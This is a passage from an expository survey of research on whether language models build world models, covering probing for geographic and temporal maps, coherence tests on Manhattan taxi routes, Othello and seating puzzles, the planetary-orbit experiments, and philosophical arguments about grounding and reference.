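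| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.885 |
| Publication date of news headlines | 0.746 |

More complex probes were barely better, and larger models generally gave better maps than smaller ones. Results were worst for New York, possibly because most of its places are obscure.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could produce such a map even if the network had none. If the activations recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could learn the countries' coordinates from its training data and put every place at the centre of its country. They therefore trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Chance would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071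 to 0.164 when the country was left out of training, so the predictions got worse but were still better than chance. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned the geography.

They also say that the model may never use a map that can be decoded from it. They therefore searched for individual units that respond to place or time, and they report basic interventions on these units as evidence of use. The decoding results show only that the information is present in the model.

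*World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises a more recent objection, about where the map comes from. It reruns published decoding analyses on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. Researchers had known since 2009 that statistics on which words occur near each other reveal the relative locations of cities, and had later used them to predict countries' populations and economic output. In a 2021 comparison, three language models, including GPT-2, predicted the coordinates of cities no better than static embeddings did. Gurnee and Tegmark criticised that comparison for using small models and only a few hundred cities, but they did not test static embeddings on their own data.

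This objection weakens the inference from a decodable map to a model of the world, because a static embedding does no processing. It does support the premise that writing carries a good deal of information about geography. Static embeddings are a serious rival explanation for maps of fixed facts, but they cannot explain a representation of a situation that changes as the text goes on, so the objection has much less force against the experiments on games. The embedding of the token C4 is the same in every game of Othello, so it cannot indicate whether the disc on C4 is black after 30 moves. Similarly, the embedding of the word "keys" cannot indicate where the keys are after somebody in a story moves them.

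### Maps built up in the prompt

Studies from 2025 and 2026 test ordinary language models on situations they could not have seen in training. In one method from 2025, each point of a 4 × 4 grid is labelled with a fruit. The model is given only a list of the fruits visited on a random walk, in which each step goes to a neighbouring point. After a long enough walk, the model's activations for the fruits are arranged like the grid, even though its training text gave it no reason to place, for example, limes next to figs.

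A study published earlier in 2026 found that models could build this map and still fail to use it. After the walk, the prompt gave them a few pairs such as "lime" and "fig", in which the second fruit was two steps to the right of the first, and they had to complete a new pair. Both openly available and commercial models failed.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues raised the accuracy of nine models from seven families by putting up to 32 complete worked examples before the question. Each example had its own walk and answers. The examples arranged the fruits differently, so the model could not copy an answer from them.

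The researchers then used a probe to test whether the model's activations showed which fruits were neighbours. The probe did equally well with or without the worked examples, and clearly better than a probe trained on random numbers, so the model had built the map in either case. Next, they erased the part of the activations that held the map and, for comparison, an unrelated part of the same size. Erasing the map did extra harm to the model's ability to answer correctly, beyond that from erasing the unrelated part, and this extra harm was greater when the prompt contained worked examples. The examples had therefore made the model rely more on a map it already had.

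Matsutani and colleagues say that this use is still partial and that the examples also helped in other ways, such as by letting the model rule out some candidate answers. The main analysis covers models with at most 14 billion weights and maps that do not change. Even so, the study directly shows that a model can give a wrong answer while its activations contain the information needed for the right one. It also shows that decoding alone cannot establish how much a model relies on the map, since the probe scored about the same whether the model relied on it a little or a lot.

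### Predicting what happens next

A system can represent the current situation without being able to work out what an action would change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *From Word to World* using text environments, which are programs that describe a situation, accept an action in words and describe the result. The language model took the program's place and, given the history and an action such as opening a drawer, had to predict the next description and whether the task was complete.

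The preprint by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compares models that received only a prompt with small models trained on tens of thousands of recorded runs. The table gives the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the real result, for one model of each kind. The last column covers longer sequences. An agent carried out a whole task inside the trained model's simulation, and the researchers then replayed its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it worked in the real environment from the start, averaged over seven agents.

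| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 | 0.67 |

The TextWorld scores understate the models' accuracy because a correct prediction in different words counted as wrong. The consistency ratios matter more than the single predictions for judging whether the models have a world model. A simulation that lost track of an object would produce actions that fail in the real environment, and such failures were fairly rare in the three environments with fixed rules. WebShop was harder, partly because nobody can deduce from the earlier text what a shop's search page will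 return.

Letting GPT-4o check actions in the simulation before taking them also raised its success on WebShop by 5.5 per cent. In Andreas's terms, the trained models work like orreries, since an agent can run them forward. But they had learned from many runs of one environment, so the prompted models' scores are better evidence of what a language model learns from general text. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the trained models also received a full description of the starting state. And because these measures cover only outputs, they cannot show whether the model tracked the situation as a whole or combined many local rules that work well in these environments.

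### Tracing an error to a wrong internal state

In the experiments on Othello and chess, researchers made a correct internal state false. Harding proposes a further criterion, Misrepresentation, which requires that a state can be wrong about the feature it represents. She argues that an account of representation should help to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In one of her invented examples, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher's suggestion is a claim about a false internal state, so there should be a way to test it.

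Millière and Buckner describe such a test. Suppose a network continues "The key to the cabinets ..." with "are", and a researcher finds that a probe for the subject's number reads "plural". She then changes the activations so that the probe reads "singular", and leaves everything else as it was. If the network now produces "is", she has evidence that a false internal state caused the error. If the probe had read "singular" from the start, she would have to look for another cause, perhaps a failure to use the information, as with the fruit grids.

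The test requires knowing what the state is supposed to represent, and the probe cannot show this. The state might track the number of the nearest noun. If so, it was right about "cabinets", and the network never represented the number of the subject. Millière and Buckner answer, as they do for the frog and the bee, that a state represents what training selected it to track. Predicting verbs well requires the number of the subject, so their answer favours the view that the state was wrong. The argument would be weaker for a network trained only on sentences in which the nearest noun is the subject, because training would have favoured both ways of tracking equally.

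*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes Harding's criterion. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so a test for whether a state is a representation need not require the capacity to misrepresent. The fruit grids support the premise, since a correct map did not produce correct answers there. But even if the criterion is unnecessary for defining a representation, correcting a state and watching the output is still a good way to find where an error arose. Using this method on an assistant's false statement about the world would require a probe that reliably detects what the model represents as true, which is much harder to build than a probe for a tile on a board.

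## Whether what they learn is coherent: street maps, board games and planetary orbits

Probes and interventions usually test one feature at a time, such as which player owns a disc or where a city is. A network could pass every such test and still represent features that do not fit together, like a city map whose two sheets show the same street in different places. To find out whether a network's representation is coherent, researchers need to test how it treats the domain as a whole.

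### A test for coherence

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that uses only a network's outputs. It applies to domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a street grid or a board game. Two histories that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations, because how the driver or player got there no longer matters. If the histories lead to different states, the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that some sequence of steps is legal from one state and illegal from the other, though the difference may not appear at the next step.

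A town with four junctions shows how the test works. Junctions C and D are the west and east ends of a street. Dead-end roads run north from C to A and from D to B.

| Junction | Legal turns |
|---|---|
| A | south to C |
| B | south to D |
| C | north to A, east to D |
| D | north to B, west to C |

Suppose a driver starts at junction C. Whether she goes north and then south, or east and then west, she ends up back at C. A network that predicts her turns should therefore allow both north and east in either case. If it allows east after one of these routes but not the other, it has treated one junction as two places, which is called a failure of compression.

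A driver can only go south from either dead end, A or B, so the next turn cannot show whether a network has confused the two. But "south, east" is legal from A and illegal from B. A network that allows that route from both, or from neither, has failed to use this difference, an error called a failure of distinction.

A network could predict south after every north turn and north at all other times. Its predictions would always be legal for a driver who starts at C or D, so it would score 100 per cent on the usual test, which checks whether the most probable next token is legal. It would also pass the compression test, since it makes the same predictions after any two routes to C. But it makes the same predictions at A as at B, so it has no record of which end of town the driver is in.

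Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a version of Connect Four in which play continues until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states. They prove that a network has recovered the whole structure of a domain if, in every state, it allows every legal next token and no illegal one. But a network can come very close to this standard without recovering any of that structure, as in the Connect Four example.

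They therefore score networks from 0 to 1 on three measures. Compression precision is how often a network allows the same continuations after two histories that reach the same state. Distinction recall is the share of the real differences between two states, such as "south, east", that the network reproduces. Distinction precision is the share of the differences in the network's predictions that are real. In the main experiments, a continuation counts as allowed if the network gives each of its tokens a probability above 1 per cent. The scores depend on this threshold. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids it by testing networks on adversarial sequences, which are chosen to make them fail.

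### The streets of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues combined New York City's public records of where Manhattan taxi rides begin and end with a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They then computed shortest paths, shortest paths after randomly changing street lengths to simulate traffic, and random walks. Each training sequence gave a route's start, destination and list of compass directions. They trained transformers with 89 million or 1.5 billion weights to predict the next token in these sequences.

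Between 96 and 99 per cent of the networks' routes for new pairs of places were legal, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97 per cent of the time. The table compares the usual tests with the three new measures.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection decoded by a linear probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
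| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with "traffic" | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A probe correctly identified the taxi's location in more than 90 per cent of cases, yet the networks often allowed different continuations when two routes had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. A probe can therefore decode the current state correctly from a network whose model of the streets is seriously incoherent.

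The researchers also drew the map that a network's routes implied. Their program started with the real intersections and added a false street only when no real street fit the route. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map looked little like Manhattan. It contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others.

A network with the right map might also produce some false streets if it made occasional slips. To check this, the researchers took correct routes and mislabelled turns at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one than the network's map was, so the difference must come from how the errors fit together.

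The incoherence mattered when the taxi had to leave its planned route. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that kept the destination reachable. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
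| Trained on random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The fall to 69 per cent suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail. The shortest-path training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of routes that long would contain any detour, and roughly that share failed.

The variety of the training routes seems to matter more than their number. Shortest paths never include a recovery from a wrong turn, whereas random walks include every kind of turn. The random-walk network also had more weights than the shortest-path network and about 39 times as many training tokens. But the network trained on paths with "traffic" was no more coherent than the shortest-path network, even though it had 14 times as many tokens and as many weights as the random-walk network.

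The low distinction scores for shortest paths may partly reflect what those networks had to predict. A good predictor of shortest paths should give a very low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, and the test then counts that turn as rejected. This objection does not apply to the detours, where the network only had to continue from a place where it had been put. It also does not explain the poor compression scores, since the shortest way onward from an intersection does not depend on how the taxi reached it.

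Vafa and colleagues found a similar result in Othello when they applied their measures to the two networks from the original Othello experiments. The network trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, and played almost perfectly after forced detours. The network trained on championship games failed to group most openings that led to the same board, and failed immediately after a forced detour. Championship games, like taxi routes that follow the shortest path, cover only a small part of what the rules allow.

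### Many local rules in Othello-GPT

A network can pass the coherence test without computing the board as a person would. In a 2024 blog post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Karvonen and three other researchers examined how the network trained on random games computes who owns each disc. They concluded that it probably combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

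One rule applies when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is often right, but when the disc on B4 or C4 has the other owner, it makes the representation wrong in the early layers, and other rules correct it later. The researchers saw many squares change back and forth between layers, as one would expect if the network were adding up evidence from rules that are usually but not always correct.

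They found similar rules for choosing legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. The researchers found 610 units in the network that respond almost exclusively to small groups of these patterns. When they switched off such units in the middle layers, the probability of the associated move fell by 1.5 per cent on average, while other moves barely changed. Other units respond to the number of moves played, which helps because a corner is never legal in the first few moves but often is near the end. Singh, Wen and colleagues have since used decision trees to find such units automatically (*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, 2025).

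In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell compares the network to Ptolemy's epicycles. The network predicts well, but its rules are tied to particular squares and could not easily be adapted to a ten-by-ten board. She suggests that people form more abstract models partly because they cannot memorize thousands of specific rules. Large networks can memorize that many, so training does not force them to find a shorter description.

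Other researchers think the contrast between rules and a model is too sharp. A comment below *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* points out that an ordinary program for checking Othello moves also runs on a processor as a long series of local checks. If the checks ran in parallel, someone without the source code might mistake them for unrelated heuristics. Another comment notes that the obvious way to compute the board takes up to 60 steps, one for each move, while Othello-GPT has only eight layers. Parallel rules that correct one another may be close to the best solution such a network can find.

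The coherence scores support this reply. The network apparently works by adding up local rules, yet it treats the same board alike whichever moves led to it. Since it also uses its representation of the board to choose moves, it has a world model in the minimal sense, and a fairly coherent one, even if the individual rules are imprecise. The rules probably do not extend to new cases, but the coherence test does not measure this because it stays within the network's training domain. The blog post does not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside the rules, and it adds that Othello-GPT may be too large for its task to be typical of language models.

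### Planetary orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could apply what it had learned to new tasks. They asked whether a network that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation, which explains the elliptical orbits Kepler described.

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. This produced 20 billion training tokens. They assigned each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins, each with its own token and a width of about 1.4% of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next positions. On solar systems outside its training data, its R² was above 0.9999. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead than that of a baseline that assumed the planets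 had not moved, and about 1,000 times smaller after 100 steps.

The researchers then applied what they call an inductive-bias probe. It tests how a network learns, whereas the probes described so far read its activations. A network can generalize from a small amount of data in many ways, and the way it does so shows what it has already learned.

In the Othello version of the test, the researchers randomly label every board position 0 or 1, so two sequences of moves that reach the same board have the same label. They train a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples and record its answers for new sequences. They do this 100 times, each time with a fresh copy and new random labels. Because the labels are random, no particular answer is correct for a board the copy has not seen. But if the network organises what it learns by board, two sequences that reach the same board should get the same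 answer as each other in every run, and sequences that reach different boards should often get different answers.

For orbits, the label was a weighted sum of the planets' relative positions, relative velocities and masses, which determine their motion. The researchers compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that received these quantities directly. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones, so it was not using Newton's quantities to generalize from the data.

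Next, they trained the network to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. For orbits in our own solar system, the network received the true forces at 1 per cent of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. The researchers then trained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions, which they call galaxies.

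| Sample | Formula fitted to the network's predictions (F is proportional to ...) |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The same procedure recovered Newton's law for all five samples when the predictions came from an oracle that knew the true state. The method can therefore find the law when the predictions are consistent with it.

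Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, but the formulas may not deserve to be called laws. All five samples came from the same network and the same set of test systems, and symbolic regression returns its best formula even when nothing simple fits. We would therefore expect five unrelated formulas if the predictions followed no simple formula. The results still mean that the network had not generalized from its training to Newton's law, but they are weak evidence that it had learned five alternatives.

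A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the planets' masses may have been impossible to work out from the orbits. The researchers therefore included two true forces from every test system in the training data. The masses are constant within a system, so the network only had to learn how the force changes with distance. When the researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, the fitted formula was m₁/eʳ, which is simpler but still wrong.

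The Othello results suggest that a network may instead keep only as much of the state as it needs to predict the next token, which is all that its training rewards. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards alike. In another experiment, networks that had learned to predict moves were trained further to reconstruct the board, and they often got it wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

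But the same paper also has evidence that training on moves gave the networks something useful. When the researchers trained transformers to say which colour had more discs, one that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. On the inductive-bias probe, however, the trained transformer was no better than the untrained one at treating identical boards alike (0.70 compared with 0.71). A network can apparently contain a good deal of information about the board without using the board to generalise from 100 examples.

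### A reply from the physics of orbits

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit experiment failed because of three choices in its design. They changed these choices one after another in simplified simulations with one planet and a single time interval.

Liu and colleagues first looked at how the network received positions. Each of the 7,000 bins had its own list of numbers, which started out random, so neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than distant ones. The network had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover each bin's position with an R² of only about 0.86. The broad layout was preserved, but the fine detail was so distorted that a circular orbit broke up into four clouds of points. A network that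 cannot locate the planet accurately has little chance of calculating 1/r².

The trouble was that the bins were too many, not too coarse. In a smaller experiment on waves, Liu and colleagues found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Halving the number of bins reduces the error in the map by a factor of 2.5, because the network sees each bin more often. But very wide bins make the predictions imprecise. Using the coordinates themselves as numbers avoids the choice, since 3.500 and 3.501 are then close from the start. This gives the network the map that it had failed to learn. It builds in the geometry of space, but nothing about gravity.

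Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates, which worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up when a network feeds its own predictions back in. Binning rounds a slightly wrong prediction to a fixed value, but continuous coordinates have no such correction, and the predicted planet would fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. They therefore added random noise to the past positions while still training the network to predict the correct next position. The noise builds in nothing about physics, but it taught the network to recover from slightly wrong histories, much as a network trained on random walks can recover from a detour. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every size of training set.

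The resulting network had learned Kepler's description of orbits, not Newton's. When it was given 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998. They recovered the gravitational force less accurately, with an R² of about 0.9. The network appears to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it.

For the last change, Liu and colleagues let the network see only the two most recent positions. R² for the force then rose to about 0.999, and for the ellipse it fell to about 0.9. A standard approximation for a planet's next position shows why:

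next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The two positions give everything here except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only those positions has to compute something close to the acceleration to predict well.

This change comes much closer to building in the answer, although it does not give the network the rule that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two. A researcher facing an unknown law would not know how many to allow. The task was also easier than the original one because the strength of the sun's pull was the same in every simulation, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass.

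The reply also does not show that the new network would pass the original test. Liu and colleagues looked for the force with linear probes, and did not train their network on a few forces to see how it extended them. They acknowledge that this kind of probing also requires knowing what to look for. Their result is good evidence that the original failure was not a general limit of transformers, but weaker evidence that a transformer would discover Newton's law without help.

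The network that fitted ellipses also predicted orbits more accurately than the one that computed forces, because an estimate based on many positions is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. This is a problem for the argument that a good enough predictor must represent what produced its data, since the better predictor here represented the shape of the path and not its cause. Its model of the orbits was true and coherent but would be of little use for a different problem, such as a planet passing close to another.

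### Training for consistency

Liu and colleagues changed the inputs, whereas Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks to predict several future tokens at once instead of only the next one. Two routes that meet at the same intersection can continue in the same ways from there, so this training should push the network to represent them alike.

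Training a network to predict several steps ahead can also have a harmful side effect. Suppose the training data contain the routes A to C to E and B to D to E. A network trained to predict two steps ahead learns that both C and D lead to E. Zhong and colleagues found that a small model trained this way also gave more weight to a step from A to D, which never occurred in the data. To discourage such illegal shortcuts, they required the network's internal prediction for a future step to match its activations after reading the real steps up to that point.

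They tested the method on the shortest-path routes from Manhattan. With eight-token prediction and the correction, compression precision rose from 0.108 to 0.143, and the share of routes that survived a 1 per cent chance of detours rose from 0.692 to 0.733, but distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285. Activations for two routes to the same place became much more similar, but the network still usually allowed different continuations after them. Its compression precision also remained well below the 0.50 that Vafa and colleagues obtained with random walks, although their network was larger and had far more data.

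### From small networks to large language models

Vafa and colleagues also applied their coherence test to eight large language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1 and C is two seats away from A" both allow only the order A, B, C, so a model should accept the same further statements after either. The table shows results for four of the models.

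| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but it usually treated equivalent sets of clues differently. So the incoherence is not limited to small networks trained on one kind of sequence. But these models are from 2024 or earlier, before developers began to train models extensively on long chains of reasoning.

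The 2025 paper did include three such reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" without saying what they were. The researchers repeated this for five solar systems, and most of the predictions were poor.

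The task has a short solution. In the paper's example prompt, the known point (−26.06, −7.01) has an outcome of 0.00002908. Multiplying the outcome by the squared distance from the sun gives 0.0212, and another known point, (−26.04, −7.08), gives the same result. Someone who thought of gravity could find the outcome at every other point by dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, so their failure suggests that they either did not recognise that it applied or did not complete the calculation. The experiment cannot show which. It was also small, and more capable models have since replaced all three.

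*Large Language Models* (2024), a paper about using the models in economic research, cites the taxi and orbit experiments and calls the evidence for world models "at best mixed". It warns economists against assuming that a model's errors are noise around an accurate picture of the world. The Manhattan map supports that warning, since random errors at the same rate distorted the map much less.

Still, large language models differ from the small networks in ways that could make them more coherent or less. The orbit network was trained only on coordinates, whereas a language model is trained on textbooks that state the law of gravitation and explain how to use it. A language model also learns from many kinds of text about the same things, and the results with random walks and random games suggest that variety makes a network more coherent. But people write for a purpose, and much of their text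 may resemble championship games more than random ones, covering common situations often and unusual ones rarely. If so, a language model might be coherent about familiar situations and much less so after something unexpected happens.

This is hard to test directly because the coherence test needs a complete list of states and rules, and nobody has one for the situations that ordinary text describes. Zhong and colleagues say they have not yet fully explored how their method applies to open-ended language. Researchers can still test whether a model treats equivalent descriptions alike in areas where they know the rules, such as seating plans, street grids and simple physics, but the results may not carry over to areas where the rules are unknown.

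## Whether words learned from text refer to anything

A street map, like those in fantasy novels, can be coherent even if the place it shows does not exist. So even if a network passed every test of coherence, that would not show what connects its internal states, and the words it produces, to actual streets, planets or people. Philosophers and computer scientists call this connection grounding. When a word picks out a particular thing, as "Paris" picks out a city, they say the word refers to it.

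### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, with programs like SHRDLU in mind. SHRDLU's symbols stood for blocks only because its programmers had decided that they did. Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have a meaning of their own, independent of the people who interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his illustration. A learner that knows no language at all has only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. It can look up one string of characters and find others, then look those up too, but it never gets to anything except more characters. The argument runs roughly as follows:

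1. The system has access only to symbols and to the patterns in which they occur.
2. Those patterns do not determine what any symbol stands for.
3. Apart from an outside interpreter, nothing beyond what the system has access to could determine it.
4. Therefore, the symbols have no meaning except what an outside interpreter gives them.

The argument fails without the third premise, which is easy to overlook. Harnad himself thought the problem could be solved. He proposed tying symbols to sensory images of objects and to detectors for the features that distinguish one category from another, and he expected neural networks to supply both well.

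The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, although it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and answers both of them itself.

1. Meaning is a relation between the form of an expression and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate.
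2. The octopus has observed only forms.
3. Nobody can learn such a relation by observing only one side of it.
4. Therefore, the octopus has not learned what the messages mean.
5. A language model trained only on text is in the same position as the octopus.
6. Therefore, the language model has not learned what its words mean.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would reveal itself when a castaway asked something like how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the castaways may never notice the switch. This change does not weaken the argument, because none of its premises concerns the quality of the replies.

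### Why a matching structure is not enough

Language models do learn a good deal about how things are arranged. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3 some colour names with their numerical screen codes, such as [255, 0, 0] for red. GPT-3 produced good codes for other colour names, which suggests that its representations of colour words are arranged much like the colours themselves.

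This does not settle what the words refer to. Suppose a network has six internal states arranged in a ring. Red, orange, yellow, green, blue and violet also form a ring. There are 12 ways to pair the states with the colours so that neighbours stay neighbours, because the first state can go with any of the six colours and the rest can follow in either direction. Nothing in the ring favours one of these pairings. The ring also matches six stations on a circular railway line.

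A more detailed structure would allow fewer ways to pair the states with colours, but some other set of things could still have the same structure. The examples in the prompt linked the states to particular colours, which the ring alone cannot do. Pairing one state with red leaves only two of the 12 possible pairings, and pairing its neighbour with orange leaves one.

We earlier ruled out a jar of coins as a map of France by requiring that a system's success depend on the match between the two. A sceptic can reply that a text predictor's success depends only on a match with other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a possible exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may lie entirely in how they combine with other expressions.

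*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's view that researchers should check whether models' representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide, instead of relying on thought experiments alone. Such studies can find the structure, but the ring shows that they would still need a theory of what makes a structure be about one thing and not another. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) looks for the answer in the structure's origin. On this view, if models' states refer at all, it is because people's use of words to refer has left traces in language, which training turns into numerical relations.

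### Names inherited from other speakers

Origins are also central to Mandelkern and Linzen's (2023) reply, *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend, Luke, who texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

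Suppose that Luke has read only one short article about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and the article confused Peano with Gödel. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false, because it actually describes Gödel. Yet a message Luke writes using Peano's name is still about Peano. So neither experience of Peano nor true beliefs about him can explain why Luke's word refers to him.

Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who explained what a word refers to by its history. In the simplest version, somebody gives a person a name, other people pick it up, and each later use traces back to that person through a chain of speakers. Speakers also defer to experts, so someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if she calls an elm a beech.

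The words in a language model's training text have such histories, whether or not the model can detect them. This directly challenges the premise that only an interpreter could supply what the patterns leave out. It does not refute Bender and Koller, whose main argument is about whether a model can learn what words refer to. Luke's case shows only that a word can refer even when the speaker knows almost nothing about its referent. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's use of "Peano" refers to Peano depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to him. They think the model's ordinary-looking use of language is evidence that it does, but they do not claim to have proved it.

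The best objection is that Kripke required a speaker to intend to use a name for the same person as the speaker she learned it from did, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be as demanding as "I mean whoever fits my beliefs", since Luke would then be talking about Gödel. It could be an implicit intention to use the word as others do, which even a small child can have. They leave open whether language models have it.

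Other philosophers whom Millière and Buckner discuss try to explain reference without the intention. Koch argues that a model's design can replace it, because a system built to reproduce patterns of use will keep its later use of a name in line with earlier use. Pepp holds that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a name. These replies work well for "Peano", but less well for new names. Lederman and Mahowald point out that models seem able to introduce names for things they have just made, such as a part of a picture drawn in text characters. No inherited chain can explain what such a name refers to. They propose attributing intentions to models if doing so best explains what the models do, which brings back the requirement that the simpler accounts avoided.

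### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question whether meaning depends on a connection to things outside language. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine could exist. They also understand "postage stamp" without having considered every possible stamp. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large packages. Something is a stamp roughly because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

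On this view, the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill illustrate it with the equation

F = m × a,

which relates force, mass and acceleration without fully defining any of them. Most people can say little about what these terms ultimately refer to, but their thoughts about the equation are not meaningless. A network whose internal states stand in similar relations would have much of the meaning too. Like Sutskever, Piantadosi and Hill think that text can teach a network about what produced the text, which here means people's concepts.

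However, relations between concepts do not determine when a sentence is true. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and behaves like water, is made of a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have connected "water" with rain, thirst and washing in the same ways. But "This glass contains water" would be true on Earth only if the glass held H₂O, and on the other planet only if it held XYZ. Similarly, the relations between colours in the colour ring do not determine when a sentence about a colour is true.

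Millière and Buckner mention another difficulty. If all of a concept's relations contribute to its meaning, changing any of them may change the meaning of every word. Two people who gave different dates for Einstein's birth would then mean different things by "Einstein", so they would not really disagree.

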